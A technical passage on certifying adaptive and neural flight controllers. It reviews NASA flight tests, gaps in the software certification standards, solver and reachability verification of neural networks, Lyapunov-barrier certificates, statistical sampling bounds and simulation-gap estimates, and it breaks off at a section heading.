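Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the oscillation mainly to one weight in the pitch network. This weight fed roll commands into pitch, which usefully cancelled the pitching that sideways stick movements now caused. With one stabilator frozen, however, any pitch command also rolled the aircraft, so the correction caused an abnormal roll response. A weight in the roll network could have compensated. When the engineers moved that weight from −0.15 to its limit of −0.5 in a model of the aircraft, the roll response became normal again.

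The weight had not changed in flight because the network did not learn from errors within the dead zone. Even while the aircraft was oscillating, its roll errors were smaller than those of an ordinary aggressive manoeuvre and stayed within that zone. A smaller dead zone would have let the network respond, but would also have made it more sensitive to small errors that did not matter.

Two pilots and a handful of flights are too few to establish whether adaptation helps on average. The flights do show that the pilot's flying determines what the network learns, which makes certification harder. Pilot A flew the same software with the same failures and had no oscillation. A successful test with one pilot is therefore weak evidence about the controller another pilot will end up with.

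### A destabilized aircraft

For another series of tests, NASA made the F-15 less stable by changing one multiplier in its software. The aircraft had canards, small surfaces ahead of the wing that turned automatically with the aircraft's angle to the airflow, and the change made them push the nose the wrong way. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* reports the results as stability margins, the standard measure for conventional controllers. The gain margin here is how far the gain of the control loop can fall before the aircraft becomes unstable. The phase margin is how much extra lag the loop can tolerate, in degrees of a cycle.

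| Canard multiplier | Tolerable fall in gain, no adaptation | Tolerable fall in gain, with adaptation | Phase margin, no adaptation | Phase margin, with adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 46% | 52% | 47° | 47° |
| −1.0 | 30% | 53% | 41° | 47° |
| −1.25 | 25% | 41% | 28° | 41° |
| −1.5 | 18% | 44% | 17° | 46° |
| −1.75 | 7% | not yet flown | 12° | not yet flown |

The best result of the F-15 programme was that the network helped more as the failure got worse, and kept the margins fairly steady. The gain in phase margin is less impressive when converted into time, because the network also made the loop faster. At a multiplier of −1.5, the tolerable extra delay rose from about 0.15 to 0.21 seconds.

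Gain and phase margins are defined for a system that does not change, so Bosworth had to calculate them with the weights fixed at their average values over the measurement. In flight the weights kept changing, so the margins do not exactly describe the controller that flew. When the pilot repeated one test manoeuvre, a sweep of increasingly fast stick movements, at −1.5, the weights did not settle. One reached its limit, and the loop gain continued to rise. As a result, the aircraft followed the reference model more closely, but its margin at high frequencies shrank and a resonance began to appear at about 15 radians per second. Bosworth warned that continued adaptation could eventually excite vibrations in the aircraft's structure.

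The learning rule causes this because it reduces the error but has no term for the stability margin. It therefore cannot respond to a shrinking margin until the aircraft begins to oscillate. The one-dimensional controller in the X-15 section had the same flaw.

### Simpler adaptive controllers

NASA's next piloted programme, a series of F/A-18 flights that ended in January 2011, tested how little adaptation was enough. Engineers added three adaptive designs of increasing complexity to a conventional controller. The simplest had one adjustable parameter in pitch and one in roll, compared with the F-15's 23 weights. The aircraft's research computers also held a copy of the production control laws for back-to-back comparison, and could simulate five combinations of control surface failures and four levels of wing damage. Nguyen later recommended the same approach for certification, with as few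 adaptive parameters and as little randomness as possible.

L1 adaptive control filters its corrections to protect the actuators. NASA flew it on AirSTAR, a scale model of an airliner flown by a pilot on the ground, so a loss of control would not endanger a crew. The controller later flew on a piloted Learjet whose computers can make the jet handle like a different or damaged aircraft, with a safety pilot who could take over.

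All these programmes imitated damage on intact aircraft, and engineers chose failures that a pilot could survive if the adaptive system did nothing. Safety required this, but it limits what engineers can learn from the tests. Belcastro argues that testing a system in a few selected conditions is insufficient because testers need to find the boundary beyond which it fails. For real damage, that boundary may lie in conditions that a flight test cannot reproduce.

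### The gaps in the certification process

Jacklin (2008), in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, reviewed the requirements of DO-178B, the predecessor of the current airborne software standard. He judged six of 25 items to be harder for adaptive software than for other software: the performance requirements, the software requirements, the verification plan, the test cases, the certification plan and the development records. He considered the other 19, such as managing versions and providing source code, about equally hard for both.

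Some developers were more optimistic and argued that ordinary methods could satisfy every item. Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues accept part of their reasoning in *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*. An adaptive program is deterministic in the sense that it produces the same output whenever it has the same inputs and starting values. But the starting values vary, because a pilot may switch adaptation on in mid-flight or the computer may restart. With different starting values, the learning algorithm may settle on a different and possibly poor solution.

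Jacklin answered that an applicant could write all the required documents, but that the standard has no measure of whether they are good enough. The FAA and its designated engineers make that judgement, and the lack of an earlier approval to compare with was itself an obstacle.

The largest technical gap was the lack of measures to show a certifier whether the controller learns the right values, whether it learns them quickly enough, and how close it is to instability. A Lyapunov proof can show that the error eventually goes away, but a damaged aircraft may have only a few seconds. The proof also requires a mathematical description of the aircraft, which damage can change. Jacklin added that few engineers understand these proofs, so an official may be reluctant to rely on them.

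Learning can also go wrong when the controller is performing well. Once the errors are small, the commands hardly vary and most of what remains in the measurements is noise, so the algorithm may fit its parameters to that noise. Engineers can prevent this by deliberately moving the controls slightly, which makes the aircraft fly less well, or by switching learning off when errors are small, as the dead zones did on the F-15.

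The alternative to proof is simulation, but the number of cases grows quickly with the number of parameters. Testing every combination of five values for each of ten parameters takes almost ten million runs. Jacklin still thought that high-fidelity simulation would be part of any approval, and that the applicant would have to show that the simulator was accurate enough.

He saw two ways to proceed when nobody could show that a controller was reliable in all conditions: require less of it, or monitor it in flight. NASA developed a monitor for the F-15 that estimated the uncertainty in the network's output. In simulator tests by Gupta, Guenther and colleagues, the uncertainty rose sharply after a failure and fell as the network adapted. The estimate is useful, but it can be low even when the network's correction is bad for the aircraft. In the same tests, the network reduced the initial lurch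 after some canard failures and made essentially no difference after others, depending on the direction of the failure.

Ten years later, in 2018, Nguyen, citing Jacklin, listed five gaps: design requirements, proofs of stability, benchmark simulations, monitoring tools and a certification plan. NASA had made some progress by drafting metrics in 2009 for stability margin, transient behaviour, steady-state error and limits on control, but Nguyen still wanted simulations and flight tests to validate them. He also thought that academic theorists and practising flight control engineers had different interests, and that some of the theorists' predictions were too conservative to use.

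### A test without an expected result

The FAA commissioned a more detailed review from NASA and the avionics company Honeywell. *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016) assessed an example controller against the objectives of DO-178B and its successor, DO-178C. The controller learns in the background and applies what it has learned when triggered by a failure or by the pilot. Some objectives, such as keeping software partitions separate, posed no special difficulty, but many others were hard to satisfy, including the seemingly modest requirement that test procedures be correct.

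A test procedure needs an expected result. The one-dimensional controller from the X-15 section multiplies an error by a gain $k$ and reverses the sign. If $k$ is fixed at 5, the tester enters an error of 1 and expects a command of −5, and any other output reveals a bug. In the adaptive version, $k$ depends on the aircraft's history. It was 2.4 after the small disturbance and 17 after the large one, so the correct command for the same error is −2.4 in the first case and −17 in the second. Without knowing $k$, the tester cannot tell a correct output from a bug. Even if the code correctly outputs −17, a gain of 17 would make the aircraft with slow actuators unstable.

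For a single parameter, the tester could set $k$ by hand and repeat the test for many values. But the F-15 controller has 23 weights, and trying only a low, a middle and a high value of each would require testing 94 billion combinations, even without varying speed, altitude or the pilot's commands.

Structural coverage does not solve this, because tests can run every line of the program and still cover only a tiny fraction of the values that the weights can take. Wilkinson and colleagues wanted a way to group together values that produce similar behavior, so that there would be few groups and one test could represent each, and a way to measure how many groups the tests had covered, but neither technique existed.

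They concluded that certification based mainly on testing was unlikely to work. Instead, an applicant should restrict the design enough to make analysis possible, by limiting each learned parameter to a range known to be stable, specifying when the controller may adapt, and monitoring it for violations with a fallback ready. Mathematical proof would then provide much of the evidence that comes from tests for ordinary software. They thought that this could fit within existing regulations, but some of the analysis tools were missing, and nobody had yet tried the whole method on a real adaptive controller.

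### What flies instead

Civil aircraft use gain scheduling. Each set of gains is an ordinary fixed controller, so engineers can test it at the speed and altitude they designed it for. Jacklin and colleagues recommend this method wherever operating conditions are predictable, and would reserve learning for unpredictable cases such as damage.

A narrower function can also provide some of the benefit. Jacklin's example is a Garmin autopilot on Cirrus light aircraft with a button that levels the wings, even from 75 degrees of roll and 50 degrees of pitch. This function does not have to learn, and it was certified as part of the autopilot, which the pilot chooses to use.

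Adaptive control has gone further in military use. Wilkinson and colleagues report that Boeing used it in production of the Joint Direct Attack Munition, a guided bomb. A controller failure in a bomb endangers no one on board, and Jacklin notes that the military may tolerate some failures in restricted airspace that would be unacceptable in civil airspace.

In January 2018, Nguyen reported that no adaptive flight control software had been certified for commercial airspace. In its later roadmap, the FAA still treats learning during operation as a research topic.

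### What freezing the policy avoids

A learned controller whose weights stay fixed after training avoids several of these problems. It cannot drift during a long flight, fit its weights to sensor noise or adapt in harmful ways to a particular pilot, and nobody has to show that it will learn fast enough. Its computing time is also easier to bound, since a simple network performs the same calculations at every step.

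Freezing the network reduces other problems but does not remove them. A tester can repeat a test and get the same output, but still needs to know whether that output is right. The requirement specified the correct output for the fixed gain of 5, but a policy that learned from rewards may have no independent standard for the correct command. Some policies also keep an internal memory of recent readings, so their output depends on past readings even though their weights do not change.

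Freezing a network also makes redundancy more useful, but only partly. Jacklin notes that two differently designed adaptive controllers may reach the same result by different paths, so a computer cannot check one against the other along the way. Identical copies of a frozen network should agree exactly when they receive the same readings, which helps detect hardware faults. But the copies share every mistake made in training, and two networks trained separately may disagree even when both are safe.

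A frozen policy still faces all the other obstacles. Its developers have to write complete requirements, justify the simulator and choose test cases from far too many possibilities. They also tend to tune reward formulas and training settings by trial and error, and Jacklin's complaint that engineers discard the record of failed attempts applies equally to this tuning.

A frozen policy can handle a jammed tail only if its training prepared it for something similar, so the developers must anticipate the damage that in-flight learning was meant to adapt to as it happened. But because the policy is a fixed mathematical function, they can try to prove what it will do for every input in a stated range.

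## Proofs and statistical guarantees inside the model

If engineers take the equations of motion as given, they can treat a trained network with fixed weights and the machine it controls as one mathematical system and check whether that system can reach an unsafe state. Proof methods can rule this out for every starting state in a declared region, while sampling methods bound its probability. A proof applies only to the machine the equations describe, and a statistical bound only to scenarios drawn from the chosen distribution, so neither guarantee extends to a real machine whose behavior or operating conditions differ from those assumed.

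### Checking a network with a solver

The easiest properties to check concern the network alone, not the aircraft. Researchers developed much of the method for checking them on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system. *A Verification Framework for Certifying Learning-Based Safety-Critical Aviation Systems* (Baheri, Ren and colleagues, 2022) describes how the system's designers modelled collision avoidance as a decision problem under uncertainty and compressed the resulting policy into a set of neural networks. Their inputs describe an encounter with another aircraft, and their outputs score the possible advisories. A typical requirement is that the network should not advise a turn when the other aircraft is far away and much slower.

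To check such a requirement, the engineer writes a condition $P(x)$ on the input $x$ and a condition $Q(N(x))$ on the network's output. A solver then searches for an input that satisfies $P$ but whose output violates $Q$. If it finds one, running the network once on that input confirms the violation. If it shows that none exists, the requirement holds for every input that satisfies $P$, which no amount of testing could establish.

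The search can be very long. Once the solver fixes which ReLU neurons are on (passing their input through) and which are off, the network is a linear formula and easy to check, but there are as many on-off patterns to try as branches in a structural coverage test. The networks in VerticalCAS, a related system that advises pilots to climb or descend, have 100 hidden neurons each and therefore about $10^{30}$ patterns. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) note in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* that the problem is NP-complete for such networks, so every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case. Solvers shorten the search by calculating bounds first, because a neuron that must be on throughout the input range needs no branching.

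### Bounding a small network by hand

Take a network with one input $x$ between 0 and 1, two neurons and one output:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(2x), \quad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x), \quad y = h_1 - h_2$$

Since $x$ is never negative, $y = 2x - x = x$, and the true output lies between 0 and 1. Interval arithmetic bounds each quantity separately, with $h_1$ between 0 and 2 and $h_2$ between 0 and 1, so $y$ must lie between $0 - 1 = -1$ and $2 - 0 = 2$. This bound is correct but three times as wide as the true range, because it allows $h_1$ to be at its minimum while $h_2$ is at its maximum, although both depend on the same $x$.

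If we feed $y$ into another copy of the two neurons and repeat, the true output is still $x$, but the bound roughly doubles with each layer.

| Hidden layers | True range | Interval bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 2 |
| 2 | 0 to 1 | −2 to 4 |
| 3 | 0 to 1 | −4 to 8 |
| 10 | 0 to 1 | −512 to 1,024 |

Suppose the command must never exceed 1.5. The network meets this requirement at any depth, but interval arithmetic cannot prove that it does, even for one layer.

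Current tools tighten the bounds in two ways. Linear bound propagation carries each value as a formula in $x$ instead of a pair of numbers. Here both neurons are always on, so the $2x$ and $x$ terms combine exactly and the bound is exact at every depth. When a neuron may be on or off, the tool encloses its kinked response between straight lines, which loses some precision. Branch and bound then divides the problem into smaller ones. Splitting the input range at 0.5 tightens the one-layer interval bound to between −0.5 and 1.5, which is just enough to prove the requirement. Splitting takes much more computation when there are many inputs, since halving the range of each of 12 inputs creates 4,096 cases.

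α,β-CROWN, a tool that combines both techniques, came first in the 2025 edition of an annual competition for network verifiers, whose benchmarks still included ACAS Xu. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that tools gained 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer. When two tools disagreed, the organizers accepted a reported violation only if the tool reporting it produced a valid counterexample.

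### Computing every reachable state

A network can satisfy every check of this kind and still crash the aircraft, because its commands change the inputs it receives next. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) therefore treats controllers as a separate class of problem, with specifications about the states of the machine under control (the "plant").

Reachability analysis starts from a set of states, such as every position within 0.4 metres of a point. It bounds the commands the network could give from any state in this set, then encloses every motion the equations allow under those commands until the next control update. The enclosure becomes the new starting set. If no enclosure contains an unsafe state, the control loop is safe for the period covered.

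The overestimation seen in the small network also occurs here, and it compounds over time. Suppose a state changes by $x_{k+1} = x_k + u_k$, with the command $u_k = -0.5x_k$. The true state halves at each step. If a tool bounds the command separately from the state, a starting range of −1 to 1 gives commands between −0.5 and 0.5, and the computed next range is −1.5 to 1.5. After ten steps the computed range is about ±58, while the true range is about ±0.001. Tools therefore track how the command depends on the state, but some error still builds up at each step.

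Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) compared four tools on 12 closed-loop problems in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*. The results give a fair idea of how large a system reachability analysis can handle.

| Task | State variables | Hidden layers | Time covered | Fastest proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeps its distance as the car ahead brakes | 6 | 5 × 20 neurons | 5 s | under 1 s |
| Rotating body avoids a set of attitudes and spin rates | 6 | 3 × 64 | 3 s | 3 s |
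| Robot drives around an obstacle | 4 | 2 × 64 | 6 s | 135 s, or 2 s after robust training |
| Quadrotor reaches a set altitude | 12 | 3 × 64 | 5 s | 33 s |
| Spacecraft obeys a speed limit near another craft | 4 | 2 × 256 | 40 s | none |

No network in the set has more than a thousand neurons. The quadrotor is the largest system for which any tool completed a proof, and the tools performed very differently on it. CORA took 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach, an extension of α,β-CROWN, split the starting region into 1,024 pieces and took 58 minutes. JuliaReach succeeded only after its developers shrank the region to a hundredth of its width in each of six dimensions.

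A system with few variables can still be difficult to verify. A cart balancing a pole has four, but its controller updates 50 times a second for 10 seconds, so errors accumulate over 500 steps. CORA's proof covers a starting region with less than 3 percent of the specified volume. On the spacecraft task, simulated trajectories looked stable, but the set CORA computed grew rapidly. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the speed limit, which is a nonlinear function of position and velocity.

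The robot's two times come from two networks of the same size. Training on whole sets of nearby states, rather than on individual states, cut CORA's verification time from 412 seconds to 2 seconds. A manufacturer that intends to prove something about a controller should therefore plan for the proof during training.

*ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) used the same 12 problems. A year later the list of solved and unsolved cases was essentially unchanged, although JuliaReach had cut the time for one double-pendulum proof from 40 minutes to 14.

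The verdict can also depend on how the controller's timing is modelled. In the single-pendulum problem, the controller updates every 0.05 seconds, and three tools proved that it meets its specification. The fourth tool, immrax, can only represent a controller that updates continuously, and under that assumption the same network violates the specification.

The VerticalCAS problem has a questionable requirement. An aircraft starts about 130 feet above another and must stay more than 100 feet away vertically for ten seconds. The tools proved this for an initial descent of 19.5 feet per second and found violations at 28.5. At 28.5, even if the pilot immediately began the strongest climb the benchmark permits, the aircraft would be within 100 feet vertically after two seconds, so no network could pass. The violation is not a near-collision, because the two aircraft would still be 23 seconds apart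 horizontally. The solver's answer is correct, but a certifier would need to fix the requirement before attributing the violations to the controller.

### Lyapunov and barrier functions

A reachability proof for five seconds says nothing about the sixth unless the final set lies inside the starting one. To cover indefinite operation, engineers look for a function $V$ of the state, related to the Lyapunov function in the X-15 section. A Lyapunov function shows that a system settles, and a barrier function shows that it stays out of unsafe states. Mandal and colleagues combine them in three conditions:

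1. $V \le \beta$ at every starting state.
2. From any state outside the goal with $V \le \beta$, one control step lowers $V$ by at least a fixed amount $\epsilon$.
3. $V \ge \alpha$ at every unsafe state, where $\alpha$ is greater than $\beta$.

$V$ starts at or below $\beta$ and can only decrease until the system reaches its goal, so it never reaches $\alpha$ on the way there and the system stays safe. If $V$ also has a lower bound, it cannot decrease forever, so the system must reach the goal.

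This method easily handles the example on which interval arithmetic failed. Suppose the system starts with $|x| \le 1$, the goal is $|x| \le 0.1$, and any state with $|x| \ge 2$ is unsafe. The function $V = |x|$ is at most 1 at the start and at least 2 in the unsafe states. Every step halves $V$, so outside the goal it falls by at least 0.05 per step. The system is therefore safe and reaches the goal within 18 steps. It actually needs at most four, but the proof gives a higher bound because it assumes the smallest fall at every step.

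The method requires analysing only one step of the loop, for all states at once. The difficulty is finding $V$. Mandal and colleagues trained a second neural network to serve as $V$ and applied the method to a spacecraft docking with another in two dimensions. The craft has a mass of 12 kilograms, small thrusters, and a speed limit that starts at 0.2 metres per second and rises slightly with distance from the other craft.

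In 4,000 simulated runs, a controller with two layers of 32 neurons, trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, always docked but obeyed the speed limit only 5 percent of the time. The team therefore trained the controller and $V$ together until both met the conditions on all the training points. The Marabou solver then searched the whole region for states that broke a condition. The team added points near each violation to the training data and repeated the process until the solver found none.

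A companion paper, *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (Mandal, Newell and colleagues, 2024), describes how the team made the problem small enough to verify. They cut the hidden layers from 256 neurons to 20 and the starting distance from 150 metres to 5. They also replaced the circular docking zone with a square inside it, and the curved speed limit with a slightly stricter one made of straight edges. The smaller network and shorter distance limit what the proof covers, but the new docking zone and speed limit don't weaken the result, since a craft that satisfies them also satisfies the originals. Several reachability methods failed even on the reduced problem.

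With a limit of 12 hours per attempt, a single certificate covered starting positions up to 3 metres from the target along each axis, and only two of five attempts succeeded. The team then chained controllers. The innermost one docks from nearby, the next brings the craft into the region where the first is proven to work, and so on outward. Five stages extended the coverage to 11 metres, and the fastest attempt took a little over 5.7 hours. The covered region is still less than 1 percent of the area of the original task.

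The guarantee of arrival also sets only a loose limit on how long arrival takes. Mandal and colleagues required $V$ to fall by at least one ten-millionth at each step, so a fall of one unit could take ten million steps, but simulated controllers of similar size docked in about 50. Jacklin made the same criticism of Lyapunov proofs for adaptive controllers.

Solvers have improved since then. Kaulen and colleagues include the α,β-CROWN team's report that a new technique more than halves the time needed to verify neural Lyapunov functions. But the proofs are still far from the task as first posed, as the spacecraft problem in the 2026 competition shows. That problem has starting positions at least 70 metres out along each axis and two layers of 256 neurons.

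### Bounds from random sampling

Statistical model checking makes a claim about how often the controller fails in a random scenario, rather than about every state. A scenario is a starting state and a full sequence of disturbances, such as sensor noise or gusts. The tester specifies a probability distribution over scenarios, draws scenarios from it independently, and simulates each one.

The reasoning behind the $3/n$ rule then applies, with scenarios in place of hours. To establish with confidence $1-\delta$ that the violation probability is at most $\varepsilon$, the tester needs an unbroken series of clean runs, and the smallest sufficient number is

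$$n = \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}$$

rounded up. With $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both at 1 percent, it is 459.

The number of runs needed depends on how small a probability the tester wants to establish, not on how many neurons the network has or joints the robot has. The simulator can include contact, friction and anything else that a solver couldn't handle.

Many published controllers fail even the 1 percent standard. In *SMC-ES*, Curcio, Mancini and Tronci (2026) tested 25 pre-trained policies from a public collection on four simulated walking and hopping robots, checking only whether the robot stayed in a healthy posture, and six passed. Researchers usually report a policy's average score over five to ten random seeds, which can look good even if the robot falls in one run out of twenty.

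Curcio, Mancini and Tronci also trained their own policies and used the violations found in each check as new training cases. The certificate for their simulated humanoid policy allows falls in up to 1 percent of scenarios, and leaves a 1 percent chance that the true rate is higher. This is weaker than their claim that the policy never falls, whatever the humanoid's initial state.

Repeated checking can also reduce the confidence, because each time developers retrain a policy and test it again, an inadequate one has another chance to pass by luck. With 459 runs per check, ten inadequate candidates would have nearly a 10 percent chance of at least one false pass. The problem is minor in *SMC-ES*, where a policy has to pass well over 1,000 consecutive scenarios, which reduces the chance per candidate to less than 1 in 20,000. A certifier should still ask how many candidates failed before the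 one submitted.

### Enlarging the region during training

Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, built the operating region into the training loop and then flew the resulting controller. They used a cart that balances a pole, which has four state variables, and a quadrotor, which has twelve and whose network sets the thrust of each rotor.

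The process starts with a conventional controller for a linear approximation of the machine. A Lyapunov calculation gives an ellipsoid of states from which that controller is provably stable and within its limits, as long as the linear model holds. This ellipsoid is the first operating region for the neural network.

Training uses an evolution strategy instead of the usual reinforcement learning. The algorithm adds a small random change to the weights in one copy of the policy and subtracts the same change in another, simulates complete runs with both, and moves the weights towards the better copy. It concentrates on the scenarios where the current policy does worst. *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (2026), which reuses the method, explains that scoring complete runs helps when a controller updates very fast, because consecutive states are then almost identical and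 methods that learn from single steps struggle.

Once a policy handles every scenario in the training set, the checker draws new ones from the whole region. Any that the policy fails on join the training set, and training resumes. If it handles them all, the algorithm stretches the ellipsoid along one axis and tries to adapt the policy to the larger region. If it cannot, it goes back to the last verified policy, keeps that axis fixed and tries the next. It stops when every axis is fixed.

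The final regions were 6.14 times larger than the mathematically certified ones for the cart-pole and 224.04 times larger for the quadrotor. The quadrotor's figure is so much larger because the algorithm measures size by volume, which grows quickly with the number of dimensions. Spread evenly over the axes, both figures amount to a stretch of about 57 percent per axis. The regions also carry different kinds of guarantee, since the smaller one has a proof for every state in a linear model and the larger one has a 1 percent bound in a nonlinear simulator.

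High dimensions create another problem for the 1 percent bound. The quadrotor's original region makes up only 0.45 percent of the enlarged one, so nearly all the random starting states lie outside it. A policy that failed from every state near a normal hover could in principle still satisfy the bound. Curcio and colleagues report no violations in a separate check of the original region. An aviation certifier would want such checks for the conditions in which the machine spends most of its time.

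The comparison included four versions of a standard reinforcement learning algorithm with domain randomization, three of them with additional safety features. None passed. On the original regions, their policies violated the constraints in 2.6 to 13.7 percent of scenarios for the cart-pole and 5.3 to 47.6 percent for the quadrotor. On the enlarged regions, the highest rates were 20 and 54 percent. The new method used far more computing, which may explain some of the difference in results. Its quadrotor policy took 14 hours on 1,000 processor cores, or 32 hours for a version trained with noise, while each standard policy took about 10 hours on one faster core.

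### The hardware trials

Curcio and colleagues tested three controllers on physical machines: the certified linear controller, the learned policy, and the version trained with noise in its sensor readings and commands. On the cart-pole, they started the cart at three distances from its target, with and without a powerful fan blowing on it. Each trial lasted 20 seconds.

| Starting distance | Fan | Linear controller settles | Learned policy settles | Noise-trained policy settles |
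|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 m | off | 19.1 s | 15.4 s | 1.2 s |
| 0.20 m | off | 20.0 s | 14.0 s | 1.4 s |
| 0.28 m | off | 19.3 s | 18.8 s | 1.7 s |
| 0.10 m | on | 18.4 s | 18.2 s | 1.4 s |
| 0.20 m | on | 19.4 s | 19.0 s | 1.7 s |
| 0.28 m | on | 2.4 s | 20.0 s | 1.2 s |

The noise-trained policy was clearly the best, though the controllers differed less in position error than one would expect from their settling times. Without the fan, the noise-trained policy's average error was 3 to 5 millimetres, compared with 8 to 23 for the linear controller. The policy trained without noise had passed the same kind of statistical check, but it was only slightly better than the linear controller and did worse in the last case.

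The quadrotor flew between waypoints in an indoor cage. The three controllers had performed about equally in the manufacturer's detailed simulator. In the cage, the noise-trained policy flew most smoothly and had the lowest tracking error, with and without the fan. The other learned policy was faster but less accurate. The linear controller was slow and failed when the fan was on. Its proof was still valid for the linear model, but that model did not include the fan.

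The most informative trials used policies from the first stage of training, which had passed the statistical check on a smaller region. The first-stage cart-pole policy trained without noise still failed to stabilize the real machine. Both first-stage quadrotor policies failed in the manufacturer's simulator, although their guarantee had held across more than a thousand random scenarios in the original simulator. The team therefore had evidence against them before any flight.

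Curcio and colleagues conclude that a larger verified region is essential for transfer and that its size can serve as a measure of readiness. Their trials support a weaker claim. A policy that can recover from more extreme states can probably tolerate more error in the model, and the final policies did transfer better on these two machines. But the cart-pole policy trained with noise worked on the real machine even after the first stage, when its verified region was small, so a large region was not essential there. Noise in training seems to have mattered at least as much as the size of the region.

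The trials also could not test the 1 percent figure, because they measured tracking error and settling time in only a few conditions. Confirming a 1 percent failure rate on hardware would take the same 459 failure-free runs as in simulation, with starting states spread over the whole region. Even that rate would be a modest standard, since it would mean almost two violations an hour if each scenario stood for 20 seconds of operation.

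### Searching for rare failures

Random sampling is an inefficient way to find rare failures. If one scenario in a million causes a crash, a tester should expect to simulate about a million before seeing a crash. Adaptive search instead uses the results so far to choose the next scenario.

Bayesian optimization, one such method, fits a statistical model to the safety margins in past runs, such as the smallest distance to an obstacle, and picks a new scenario where the predicted margin is small or very uncertain. Adaptive stress testing instead trains a second policy to act as the environment. This policy chooses the gusts and sensor errors, and earns a reward for causing a failure through disturbances that are as likely as possible. It can therefore find a plausible sequence of small disturbances that cause a crash only in combination.

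Baheri and colleagues propose running both kinds of search on a mixture of simulators, using a fast, crude one to find suspicious scenarios and a slow, detailed one to confirm them. In preliminary experiments in a simple grid world, this approach needed fewer runs of the detailed simulator while finding as many failures as possible. They also report that adaptive stress testing misses particularly sparse failures and tends to return to failures similar to those it has already found.

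A failure found by adaptive search is as conclusive as one found by a solver, because anyone can replay it in the simulator. Finding no failure is much weaker evidence. The formula for random sampling works because each run is an independent draw from the declared distribution, so a policy that fails 1 percent of the time has a 1 percent chance of completing 459 runs without a failure. Adaptive search has no such formula, because each scenario depends on the previous results. The search may also use all its runs on scenarios close to a near miss that never becomes a crash.

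A controller might fail only when a gust arrives within a particular tenth of a second during a turn, while its safety margin looks normal otherwise. Earlier runs would then not help an adaptive search find that moment. Ten thousand random runs would almost certainly find a failure that occurs in 1 percent of random scenarios, but ten thousand adaptive runs might miss it.

Search is therefore the better way to find faults during development, when engineers can still fix them. Once the policy is final, they can test it on random scenarios not used in its training to estimate how often it still fails across the distribution those scenarios were drawn from.

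## Measuring how far a simulator can be trusted

In the inequality from the first section, $\delta$ is the largest amount by which the real failure probability can exceed the model's. Solvers and random sampling cannot measure it, because both work only inside the model. Engineers can instead bound the error in the equations of motion, or run matching trials in simulation and on hardware and compare the scores. If an older controller is operating safely, they can also use its records to judge a new one without having to trust the simulator.

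### Bounding the error in the equations

A proof about an inaccurate model still holds for the machine if the model's error has a known limit and the proof allows for it. For example, a reachability tool can widen its enclosure by a margin at each step, so that the enclosure covers any machine that stays within that margin of the equations.

Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, compute such a margin from data. They compare the simple equations $f$ used to design a controller with a detailed simulator $\hat f$ that includes random noise $w$. Given the same state $x$ and command $u$, each predicts the state one time step later. The simulation-gap function $\gamma$ is a limit on how far apart the predictions can be, on average over the noise:

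$$\left|\mathbb{E}_w[\hat f(x,u,w)] - f(x,u)\right| \le \gamma(x,u)$$

Each state variable has its own limit $\gamma$, which depends on the state and the command because a model may be accurate in gentle driving but inaccurate in sharp turns. A single worst-case limit would make the controller too cautious everywhere.

To find $\gamma$, the team picks sample states densely enough that every possible state lies within $\epsilon$ of a sample. They run the detailed simulator 1,000 times for each combination of sample state and permitted command, and average the results. An optimizer then fits the lowest function of a chosen form, such as a polynomial, that lies above every measured difference plus an allowance for averaging error.

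This covers only the sampled states. The method covers the states in between with a Lipschitz constant $L$, the fastest rate at which the quantities involved can change as the state changes. Suppose the two predictions of a car's speed differ by 0.03 m/s at one sample, every speed is within 0.1 m/s of a sample, and $L$ is 0.2. The difference near that sample is at most $0.03 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.05$ m/s.

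The team also estimates $L$ from data, which is a weakness. When a foot hits the ground or a gripper slips, the force changes almost instantly, so the true $L$ can be huge in places the samples missed. The number of samples needed also grows quickly with the number of state variables, as the number of cases does when a solver splits its input range.

### The 44 collisions

The main test used a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that had to reach a target without hitting obstacles. An earlier version of the method treated the detailed simulator as deterministic. A controller built on that version's bound collided 44 times in 1,000 runs from the same starting point, because noise sometimes pushed the robot off the path the designers expected. A controller built on the new bound had no collisions in 1,000 runs.

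By the $3/n$ rule, those collision-free runs put the collision rate from that one starting point below about 0.3 percent. The theorem's guarantee covers more states but is weaker, because it holds with a stated probability of 95.95 percent and only for the average trajectory. The average trajectory can be safe even when individual runs are not. If half the runs veer left into one pillar and half veer right into another, their average passes between the pillars.

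The published figures are also hard to reconcile. The bound on the robot's position comes to about 0.11 per step, but the paper's formula and constants give about 0.022. Even the smaller figure is more than twice the distance the robot can cover in a step (0.01, at its top speed of 1), which makes it hard to see how a worst-case design could guarantee progress towards the target. The stated variance limits, put into the paper's formula, give a confidence of about 57 percent. That confidence applies to one state and command at a time, while a controller needs the bound to hold for all of them together. The simulated runs are better evidence for this controller than the theorem is.

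In these experiments "reality" was another simulator. The TurtleBot drove in Gazebo, and a second case study, a pendulum, ran in PyBullet. Sangeerth and colleagues therefore measured the gap between a simple model and a detailed one, and they assume that the detailed one is close to the world. They plan to measure the gap with real data later. The method would still work mathematically, but the sampling would have to change. Covering the TurtleBot's three variables at the published spacing takes almost five million sample states, each with 441 possible commands, and nobody can put a physical robot in all those states and repeat each command 1,000 times.

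### How little a few physical trials show

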